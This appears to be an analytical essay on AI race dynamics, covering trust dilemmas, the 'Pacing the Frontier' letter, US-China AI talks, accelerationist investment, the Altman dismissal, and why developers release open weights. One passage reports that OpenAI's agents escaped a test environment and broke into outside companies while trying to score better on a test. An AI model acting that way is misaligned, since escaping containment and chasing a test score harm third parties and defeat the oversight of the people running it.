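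Two developers in a trust dilemma will keep going slowly if they trust each other, but will keep racing if each expects the other to race, even though both would prefer to go slowly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites researchers who think the real contest between states is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It also distinguishes between a front-runner, which can pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

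*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the point about laggards. In the experiment, paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers had also expected the level of risk to affect choices, but the data did not support that. Participants in a laboratory game differ greatly from a government or a company board, but the result suggests that a false belief about being behind could do real damage.

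The history of the atomic bomb is more worrying. Physicists urged the American government to build one because they feared that Germany would do so first. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The work continued even though the original reason for it was gone, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project on moral grounds.

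*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the usual theory of investment favours waiting when a mistake would do great harm, but argues that people who see coming second as an infinite loss will drop safeguards to go faster. Someone who talks about losing to China in this way is no longer comparing risks, because no finite danger can outweigh an infinite loss.

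The race is real. American companies compete fiercely, and Moonshot is close behind them. But the race's intensity depends partly on what the participants believe about one another, and they can change some of those beliefs by letting others check what they are doing.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, including both technical methods and institutions. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It also points out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

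The letter had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter's timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, in which its own agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies while trying to score better on a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, usually a leading proponent of acceleration, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording.

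OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He suggested that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Another OpenAI employee assured his accelerationist followers that he would fight to keep a pause from becoming permanent.

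The letter's critics disagreed with each other. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for two decades, called the letter progress but thought it far too mild for a technology that might kill everyone. Others saw it as the beginning of an international tyranny. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz collects these replies and defends the vague wording, arguing that fewer people would have signed a stronger letter. One of his readers doubted that the letter would change anything, because the American government did not want to hand important decisions to international bodies. Although some of the signatories were famous, by one estimate only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed on the first day.

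The most practical objection is that nobody can yet verify a slowdown. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide, but a government would also have to know what they were being used for. Mowshowitz mentions research showing that an outsider can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough detail. That could help inspectors check a declared training run, though not find an undeclared one.

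In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Amodei called it only "a start". Because it doesn't limit speed, each company still gains as much by going faster, and in Gan's model the accord does not slow the race.

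### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about the pace of its development. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

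Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. EconoTimes notes that China's official account of the talks describes no specific safety mechanism.

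The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. He added that competition for supremacy would not affect this. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

An incident channel and a promise about weapons are worth having, and they weaken the claim that China cannot be a partner in anything. Rivals can agree on limits while competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear tests in 1963. But a ban on tests in the air was fairly easy to check from a distance. Until the American and Chinese governments can check each other's data centres with similar confidence, officials in each country can reasonably worry that the other would cheat on a slowdown.

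## Accelerationist beliefs and investment in AI

A slowdown like the one Amodei called for would leave much expensive equipment underused, so investors have a large financial interest in preventing one. Many of the best-known accelerationists are investors. Their belief in acceleration may be a reason they fund AI or a result of having money in it.

Accelerationist belief combines a forecast that AI will soon be enormously useful, and therefore profitable, with a value, that people should speed AI up even when doing so is unprofitable. Plenty of people who fear AI share the forecast, and anyone who holds it and wants to get rich will invest. Only the value would lead an investor to do something that an ordinary profit-seeker would not.

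### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen's firm is the most prominent investor to openly hold accelerationist ideas, and it has raised money very quickly. Like other venture capital firms, it collects money from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will become huge. In January 2026 it announced just over $15 billion for new funds, including $6.75 billion for companies already growing fast, the largest part, and $1.7 billion each for AI infrastructure and for applications.

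Other firms were struggling to raise money at the time. According to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026), American venture firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, down from nearly $223 billion in 2022, mainly because limited partners wanted money back from earlier funds before committing more. Andreessen Horowitz then added a $2.2 billion cryptocurrency fund in May, according to *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026) by its lawyers, Cooley. At the end of August it announced the Machine Age Fund for AI hardware and enlarged its growth fund to $8.5 billion. In total, it raised about $20 billion in eight months, compared with $7.2 billion in its previous big fundraising round, in April 2024.

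The firm gives different reasons to different audiences. Ben Horowitz, its other founder, told the public in *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) that it is "fundamentally important for humanity that America wins" in technology, starting with AI and crypto. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Machine Age Fund* opens similarly, with a call to "open the throttle", and describes the AI build-out as a "social and national imperative". But most of the announcement is about a hardware shortage. Suppliers are used to growing by 20 to 30% a year at most, while demand for AI requires them to more than double. Anyone who can relieve that shortage will make a lot of money, which is enough to explain why a venture firm would want to own the suppliers.

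Three days later, George and Raghuram (2026), the partners who run the growth fund, hardly mentioned ideals in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*. They wrote that they saw "no upper bound" on companies' demand for AI computing, so raising more money was the obvious thing to do for founders and limited partners.

The firm's holdings also look like those of an investor who wants a stake in whichever company wins. It has backed OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. The OpenAI stake would be hard to explain if the firm cared mostly about openness. Its recent hardware investments include Unconventional AI, Nexthop and Heron Power. It has also invested in developers of open models. In December 2023 it led a €385 million investment in Mistral, the French start-up, and in 2024 it led the first funding round of Black Forest Labs, a German company that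 publishes the weights of some of its image generators. Andreessen was also a director of Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models. A Fortune headline in December 2023 called such ties "awkward", since he was also betting on Meta's start-up rivals.

The belief better explains the grants that the firm began giving in 2023 to people who build open-source AI tools, because it took no shares in return. The grants were small relative to its funds, and cheap open tools also help the start-ups it owns, but an investor seeking only profit would probably have asked for equity.

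Venture capitalists also have financial reasons to adopt accelerationist beliefs. Firms typically charge their limited partners about 2% of a fund each year, whether or not its start-ups succeed. On $15 billion, that would be $300 million a year, so a firm gains from a story that persuades people to commit more money. Investors can lose only what they put in, so a fund loses no more if an AI company causes a catastrophe than if the company quietly goes bankrupt. In the earlier example of two developers, a developer who counts a disaster as 0 always races, and venture funds account for disasters in roughly the same way.

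Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI in March 2023, three months before Marc Andreessen's first essay on AI and seven months before his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. This order does not show that the investment came before his beliefs, because he had argued since at least 2011 that software would transform every industry. That optimism could have caused both the investment and the essays.

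Garry Tan has less freedom to invest according to his beliefs. He runs Y Combinator, which gives hundreds of new companies a year the same $500,000 deal and makes nearly all its money from the few that become very large. Most of the companies it funds now build products on other developers' models, so they benefit from cheap models and light regulation. Tan's support for e/acc matches these companies' interests, so it is poor evidence of whether he invests according to his beliefs.

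### Extropic

If accelerationists put their beliefs ahead of returns, they should be keen to invest in Extropic, because its co-founder Guillaume Verdon also founded e/acc. Verdon and Trevor McCourt, both quantum computing researchers from Google, started the company in 2022. According to Deep Tech Week, which organises technology events, Extropic raised $14.1 million in December 2023 in a round led by Kindred Ventures. The individual backers included the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere. Deep Tech Week does not list Andreessen Horowitz among the backers.

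Extropic set out to use the random jitter of electrons, which ordinary chips spend energy suppressing. Its basic component is a probabilistic bit, or pbit, a tiny circuit that keeps flipping between −1 and 1. Each pbit's neighbours influence the odds. In the design for its new chip, Z1, the probability that a pbit takes the value 1 is

p = σ(2h + 2 Σ J s),

where h is the pbit's own bias, s is the current value of each neighbour, J is the strength of the connection, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With no bias and neighbours that add up to 0.5, the probability is 73%. Engineers choose the values of h and J so that, after many rounds of flipping, the chip settles into patterns that appear as often as they should in the problem at hand. The chip then delivers random samples almost for free, while a conventional processor has to calculate each one.

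Extropic has made bold claims from the start. It came out of secrecy with a superconducting prototype, as Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* reported, and said it would make AI chips "many orders of magnitude" faster and more efficient than existing ones. It has since moved to ordinary transistors. In autumn 2025 it announced X0, a small test chip, and it has shipped dozens of desktop machines built around the chip. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduces Z1, which has 269,568 pbits and uses less than a watt. The company has finished the design and plans to give early users access in 2027. It says the system could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as graphics processors "for the right workloads".

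The evidence for that figure comes from simulation. In August 2026 the company's researchers published *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for translating programs into a form that Z1 could run. They state that they ran all their demonstrations in software, on a model of the device. They estimate that one round of updates across the whole chip would use about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. Their examples include a random walk, a model of births and deaths in a population, and a simulation of financial markets.

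None of these is a language model. Today's language models use most of their energy multiplying large tables of numbers, while each Z1 pbit is connected to only 16 others nearby, so running the models on the chip would require redesigning them. The saving also applies only to the part of the work the chip takes over. If that part accounts for half of a program's energy use, even a 10,000-fold saving cuts the total by only about half.

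Extropic's largest potential backer is the American government. On 29 July 2026 the company signed a letter of intent with the Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, one of seven announced in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The department would receive a minority stake. The letter is non-binding, as Extropic (2026) acknowledges, and the money depends on further negotiations and on the company meeting its milestones. Verdon has adapted his philosophy to his new partner. He once called the product of watts and intelligence per watt the ultimate good for civilisation, but in its announcement the company describes it as the measure of a nation's strength.

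Investors have put far more into chip start-ups with no link to e/acc. Etched, which makes chips for running trained models, raised $700 million in August at a $21 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). London's Fractile raised $720 million in November at a $7 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*). Verdon's approach also has backers outside e/acc. Normal Computing, a rival thermodynamic chip company, raised $50 million from Samsung's venture arm (Goldman, 2026, *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*), and the British research agency ARIA has promoted Normal Computing's first chip.

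Unconventional AI is the most telling comparison, because it also aims to save energy by letting the physics of circuits do the computing. In December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz helped lead the company's first round of $475 million. The firm chose to invest in this idea through a founder, Naveen Rao, who had already sold two AI companies.

### The four largest spenders

Venture capital is small compared with the largest technology companies' own spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure (capex) of $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 fundraising in ten days. The forecasts in this table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the last column compares the October figure with each company's 2025 revenue.

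| Company | 2026 capex, forecast in January | Forecast in October | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 31% |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 50% |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | 56% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 70% |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

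Their executives mostly talk about customers and competitors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that customers use new capacity as fast as Amazon can install it.

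This can be sound reasoning even for someone who doubts the boom. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres. If demand arrives, it makes a profit of $50 billion, while a company that did not build loses $50 billion of its existing business to rivals that did. If demand does not arrive, the company can still use the buildings for other work, and loses $40 billion. With p as the chance that demand arrives, it should build if

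100p > 40(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 29%. Without the threat to its existing business, p would have to be above 44%. The figures are invented, but they show why a search company that fears chatbots might build data centres it expects to regret. The four companies could waste a great deal of money between them in this way, since some of the business that each is protecting would only have gone to another of the four.

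Beliefs affect this calculation through p. Executives who expect AI to do most human work within ten years will build more than those who expect it to be a useful tool. But that belief is still a forecast, and they can hold it without thinking that faster AI is good for the world.

Meta is the most likely exception. It spends the most relative to its size, and it uses most of its computing power itself, while the other three rent much of theirs to customers. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot overrule him, and he can keep funding what he believes in long after other investors would stop. Meta's virtual reality division has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, and he funded it for years before making serious cuts. But his convictions are about the products he wants Meta to own, and they have changed with the market.

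### Whether belief changes what investors do

An investor who valued acceleration for its own sake should be willing to back projects with poor expected returns. There is little evidence of this beyond a few grants and a small stake in Extropic, and that stake could still earn a large return if the company's chip works.

Such an investor would presumably also avoid developers that warn about AI, but there is clearer evidence that investors fund them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its chief executive has warned for years that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in it, as has Founders Fund, whose co-founder Peter Thiel has long complained that fear of technology holds back progress. Andreessen Horowitz backed Safe Superintelligence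 in 2024, although that company had no product and said it would not release one until it had built a safe superintelligence.

Anthropic's valuation is strong evidence that accelerationists do not decide where investors put their money. Anyone who refused on principle to buy its shares in February missed the chance to double their money in three months. The valuation is weaker evidence of what investors think of caution, because Anthropic warns about AI but also builds it as fast as its rivals, and a reputation for safety may help it sell to banks and hospitals. Investors also agreed to that price before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, so it does not show what they would pay for a company whose growth a government had restrained.

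Holding on through losses would be a third sign of belief, but the big companies have not yet faced that choice. The five largest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). They can spend this much without making a loss because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it will be in use. Sales are still growing too. In October, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*).

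If demand fell and the companies kept building, accelerationist belief would become a more plausible explanation, but the expectation of profit could also explain it. Investors in British railways in the 1840s and in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s built far more than anyone needed because they expected to get rich.

Research on investors' politics shows that beliefs can influence investment, but not that accelerationist beliefs do. Joseph Engelberg and colleagues followed 40 million Americans for *Partisan Entrepreneurship* and found that Republicans and Democrats each start relatively more companies when their own party holds the presidency. They estimate that this shifted about 170,000 new firms between the two groups over 13 years. The most likely reason is that people become more optimistic about the economy when their party is in charge, so they are again acting on a forecast.

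David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra (2019) measured values more directly. They surveyed technology entrepreneurs and found that most supported higher taxes on the rich, including themselves, but were unusually hostile to regulation. Computer science students, who did not yet have companies to protect, showed some of the same pattern. This counts against the idea that such views are only a cover for financial interests, but it does not show that the views affect what anyone funds.

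A researcher could compare investors who call themselves e/acc with similar investors who do not, to see whether the first group accepted lower returns. Venture funds usually run for about ten years, so results for money raised in 2026 will not be complete until the mid-2030s.

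## Why developers release models and why some give the weights away

After investors fund a model, its developer has to decide when to release it and whether to publish the weights or only sell access. Accelerationism is a belief about speed, so it bears most directly on the timing, but most accelerationists also favour open weights. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* compares their reasoning to the American gun lobby's: if the best defence against a bad AI is a good one, as many people as possible should have one.

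Developers have several possible motives for releasing models, and each would lead to different behaviour:

| Motive | What a developer with this motive would do |
|---|---|
| Belief in openness | Publish its best models, with data and code, even at a cost to itself |
| Belief in speed | Release models as soon as they work, and publish weights if that speeds progress |
| Making a rival's product cheap | Give away what rivals sell, and keep what it sells itself |
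| Winning users and staff | Publish whatever brings attention and goodwill |
| Being behind | Publish while it trails, and stop once it catches up |

The third motive is known in the software business as "commoditise your complement", a phrase from a 2002 essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky. Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. Suppose a customer will pay up to $100 for an AI service that needs both a model and chips to run it on. If the model's owner charges $60, the chip maker can charge at most $40. If somebody gives away an equally good model, the chip maker can charge up to $100. The chip maker therefore gains from free models even if it earns nothing from them directly.

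Motives also differ within a company. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, examined 43 cases of companies donating AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Individual developers often proposed and argued for the donations, while the companies hoped to attract outside contributors, cut development costs and influence industry standards. An engineer may support a release out of a belief in openness, while a manager approves it because it saves money. The donations were software tools, not models, but motives could easily differ in the same way when a company releases weights.

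### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known dispute over the speed of releases took place at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the non-profit board that then controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

Many journalists saw Altman's removal as part of a battle of ideas. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described it as the most dramatic sign yet of a divide between "doomers", who feared AI, and "boomers", who wanted more of it faster. The Free Press noted that Altman had tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022, and quoted a source who said that almost all the employees threatening to quit had the e/acc mindset. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties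 to effective altruism. Columbia Journalism Review found other theories in the press, including one about a secret technical advance, which several sources later dismissed.

The first evidence against the ideological reading came within days. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, had called for slower AI development. But when he took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

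In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a loss of trust between him and the board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or "the pace of development". OpenAI had an interest in that finding, and the committee that hired the lawyers belonged to the board that Altman was about to rejoin. But the directors who had removed him also described a loss of trust. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. The board was already discussing whether to fire him.

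Many of the people involved testified under oath in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he had spent at least a year considering the removal. Reuters reports that he had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a 52-page document for the board. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Toner complained about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra.

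These witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati have both founded competing companies, though Sutskever also holds OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle anything about Altman's conduct. Still, Sutskever wrote his document before Altman's dismissal, and people who disagreed about whether Altman should go described him similarly.

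The ideological reading has some truth, because the board's main duty was to make sure that OpenAI developed AI safely, and it could not do that if it could not rely on what its chief executive told it. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had expressed "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without proper communication with the board. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.) Toner's paper also praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and criticised the rush that followed ChatGPT. Speed was therefore part of the background, but the available evidence suggests that the board dismissed the chief executive over honesty and oversight.

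The employees' revolt does not show that they were accelerationists either. Murati told the court that Altman had undermined her, yet she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

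Competition explains the timing of the early chatbots better than either ideology does, because a cautious company has much less reason to wait once a rival has released something similar. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and used it only for research. It began selling access in March 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and explained that the gap between Claude and what the public already had had narrowed. Google had also kept its chatbots from the public, but announced Bard ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to that from nuclear war, but The Economist noted that none of the companies behind it paused its work.

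### OpenAI from open to closed and partly back

OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Its founders were less committed to openness than this suggested. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI, which did not require sharing the science, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to answer Musk's complaint that it had betrayed its principles.

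The email is good evidence that OpenAI used openness to attract staff. It also shows that safety was a concern from the start, since Sutskever was responding to Scott Alexander's essay on what might happen if unscrupulous people could copy a powerful AI. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible paragraphs, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full weights.

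OpenAI began selling access to its models with GPT-3 in 2020 and kept the weights private. It said that the income would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. In 2023, it also withheld GPT-4's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for now, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said that the company had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

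By then free models had become a threat to OpenAI. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which competed with OpenAI's paid image generator. Messages in *Highlights musk v altman openai*, a selection of evidence from the lawsuit, show that OpenAI's leaders worried about Stability AI that year, and that Sutskever feared they were treating open source as a "side show".

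OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025. Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not everyone there agreed and that it was not the highest priority. This change of mind led to gpt-oss, a pair of models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. Altman said that he wanted the world to build on open models made in the United States and based on democratic values.

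OpenAI evidently took misuse seriously. It postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. The company was equally careful in choosing what to give away. By its own account, the larger model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of its cheaper closed models. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, which was much better and stayed closed.

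### Meta and the "no moat" memo

Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Hobbyists soon adapted Llama to run on laptops and follow instructions. In a memo leaked in May, a Google engineer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors. He thought open-source models would win and that Google should "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us", as Osborne quotes it.

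The memo was right that followers could catch up cheaply, since open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. But it also predicted that this would ruin the sellers of closed models, and those companies have instead grown enormously. Google took only part of the memo's advice. Since 2024 it has published the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, but it keeps its best Gemini models closed.

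Meta came much closer to following the advice, and its leaders were frank about why. When Llama 2 came out in July 2023, Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's public affairs, wrote that "openness isn't altruism". Zuckerberg later said much the same about Llama 3, explaining that more users would help Meta improve it. He had already seen this work with PyTorch, a free programming tool for AI that Meta created. Because researchers elsewhere used it, Meta could easily adopt their inventions.

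Llama 2's licence is evidence of what Meta wanted from openness. It let almost anyone use the model for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. A developer that released its model only because it believed in openness would not have needed this rule. The rule makes sense if Meta wanted many people to improve its model but did not want to help its largest competitors.

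In his fullest defence of openness, published in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must have access to the best technology without depending on "a competitor's closed ecosystem where they can restrict what we build", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. He had resented Apple's control over Meta's phone apps for years. His case for openness is the complement argument from a buyer's side. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it needed AI mainly for its own products, and a strong free model would stop OpenAI or Google from charging it whatever they liked.

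Zuckerberg also argued on safety grounds that if everybody has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Time that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to strengthen their power. Whether or not Zuckerberg's argument is sound, it applies to a company's best model as much as to its second best.

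That became awkward as Meta's plans changed. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg then spent heavily on hiring a new team to build superintelligence. In July he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). The new team's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 with closed weights. Fortune (2026) calls it even more proprietary than the models rivals sold, because at first only Meta and a few chosen partners could use it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

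Meta partly kept that promise on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, along with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors that it could still compete.

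Meta's two October releases are the most useful test of its motives, because they came three days apart. On 12 October, *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which customers could use only through Meta's own paid services. On 15 October, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Two powerful desktop computers can run it. Meta said it was publishing the weights because it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models".

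Meta had just kept its best models private and released the weights of a weaker one, Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Wonder, one of the models Meta kept, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. He ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that anyone could already download. He thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already moved on to version 1.3. Releasing Muse Spark Open therefore gave competitors little that they could not get elsewhere.

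Safety may have played some part in the choice. Meta gave Muse Spark Open the additional training to make it harder to misuse when people run it without other safeguards, and it would have had stronger reasons for caution with a more capable model. But the licence suggests a commercial motive. Any company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before it builds the model into its products. Lambert notes that other leading providers of open models use similar terms to get a share of the revenue when someone else resells access. Meta had no important business selling access to models in 2024, but it had one by late 2026, and it kept its most valuable models closed.

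### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

Chinese developers publish more of their best work than American ones do, and they don't all give the same reasons.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained in a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 36Kr why the company releases its models openly. He said that keeping models closed source gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes this fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw his team and what it learned as DeepSeek's lasting advantage. He thought DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that engineers feel proud when others build on their work. He saw openness as more a matter of culture than of business, and thought it earned the company respect.

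DeepSeek's behaviour mostly supports him. It published R1 under a licence that lets anyone sell the model or train another on its outputs, with no special terms for large companies. It has kept publishing since R1 made it famous, when it could have tried to charge much more. It has the best claim of any commercial developer to believe in openness, although it too keeps its training data private. DeepSeek can afford to give its models away because Liang also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for its early work, so it did not need to earn much from them.

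Moonshot sold access to closed models until DeepSeek's success showed how much publishing a model could help a little-known company. It published Kimi K2's weights in July 2025. A member of the team wrote soon afterwards that the first reason was reputation, since a closed Kimi K2 would have attracted far less attention. The second was free help, since outsiders had adapted the model to run on cheaper hardware within a day. He also thought that openness forces a company to be more disciplined, because published weights have to work for other people, whereas a company can hide a clumsy system behind its own website.

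Chinese developers also publish weights to reach the many Western companies that will not send confidential data to servers in China but may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own. The developers' own statements tend to leave this reason out. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models are adopted far more widely than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, which suggests that this distrust is strong even when the weights are public. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, which limits how many customers they can serve themselves, so they lose less when other companies serve their models.

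This may be why Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 12 days after launching it, even though the model was close to the top of the Intelligence Index. If Moonshot opened its models only because they were behind, it would have hesitated to publish these weights.

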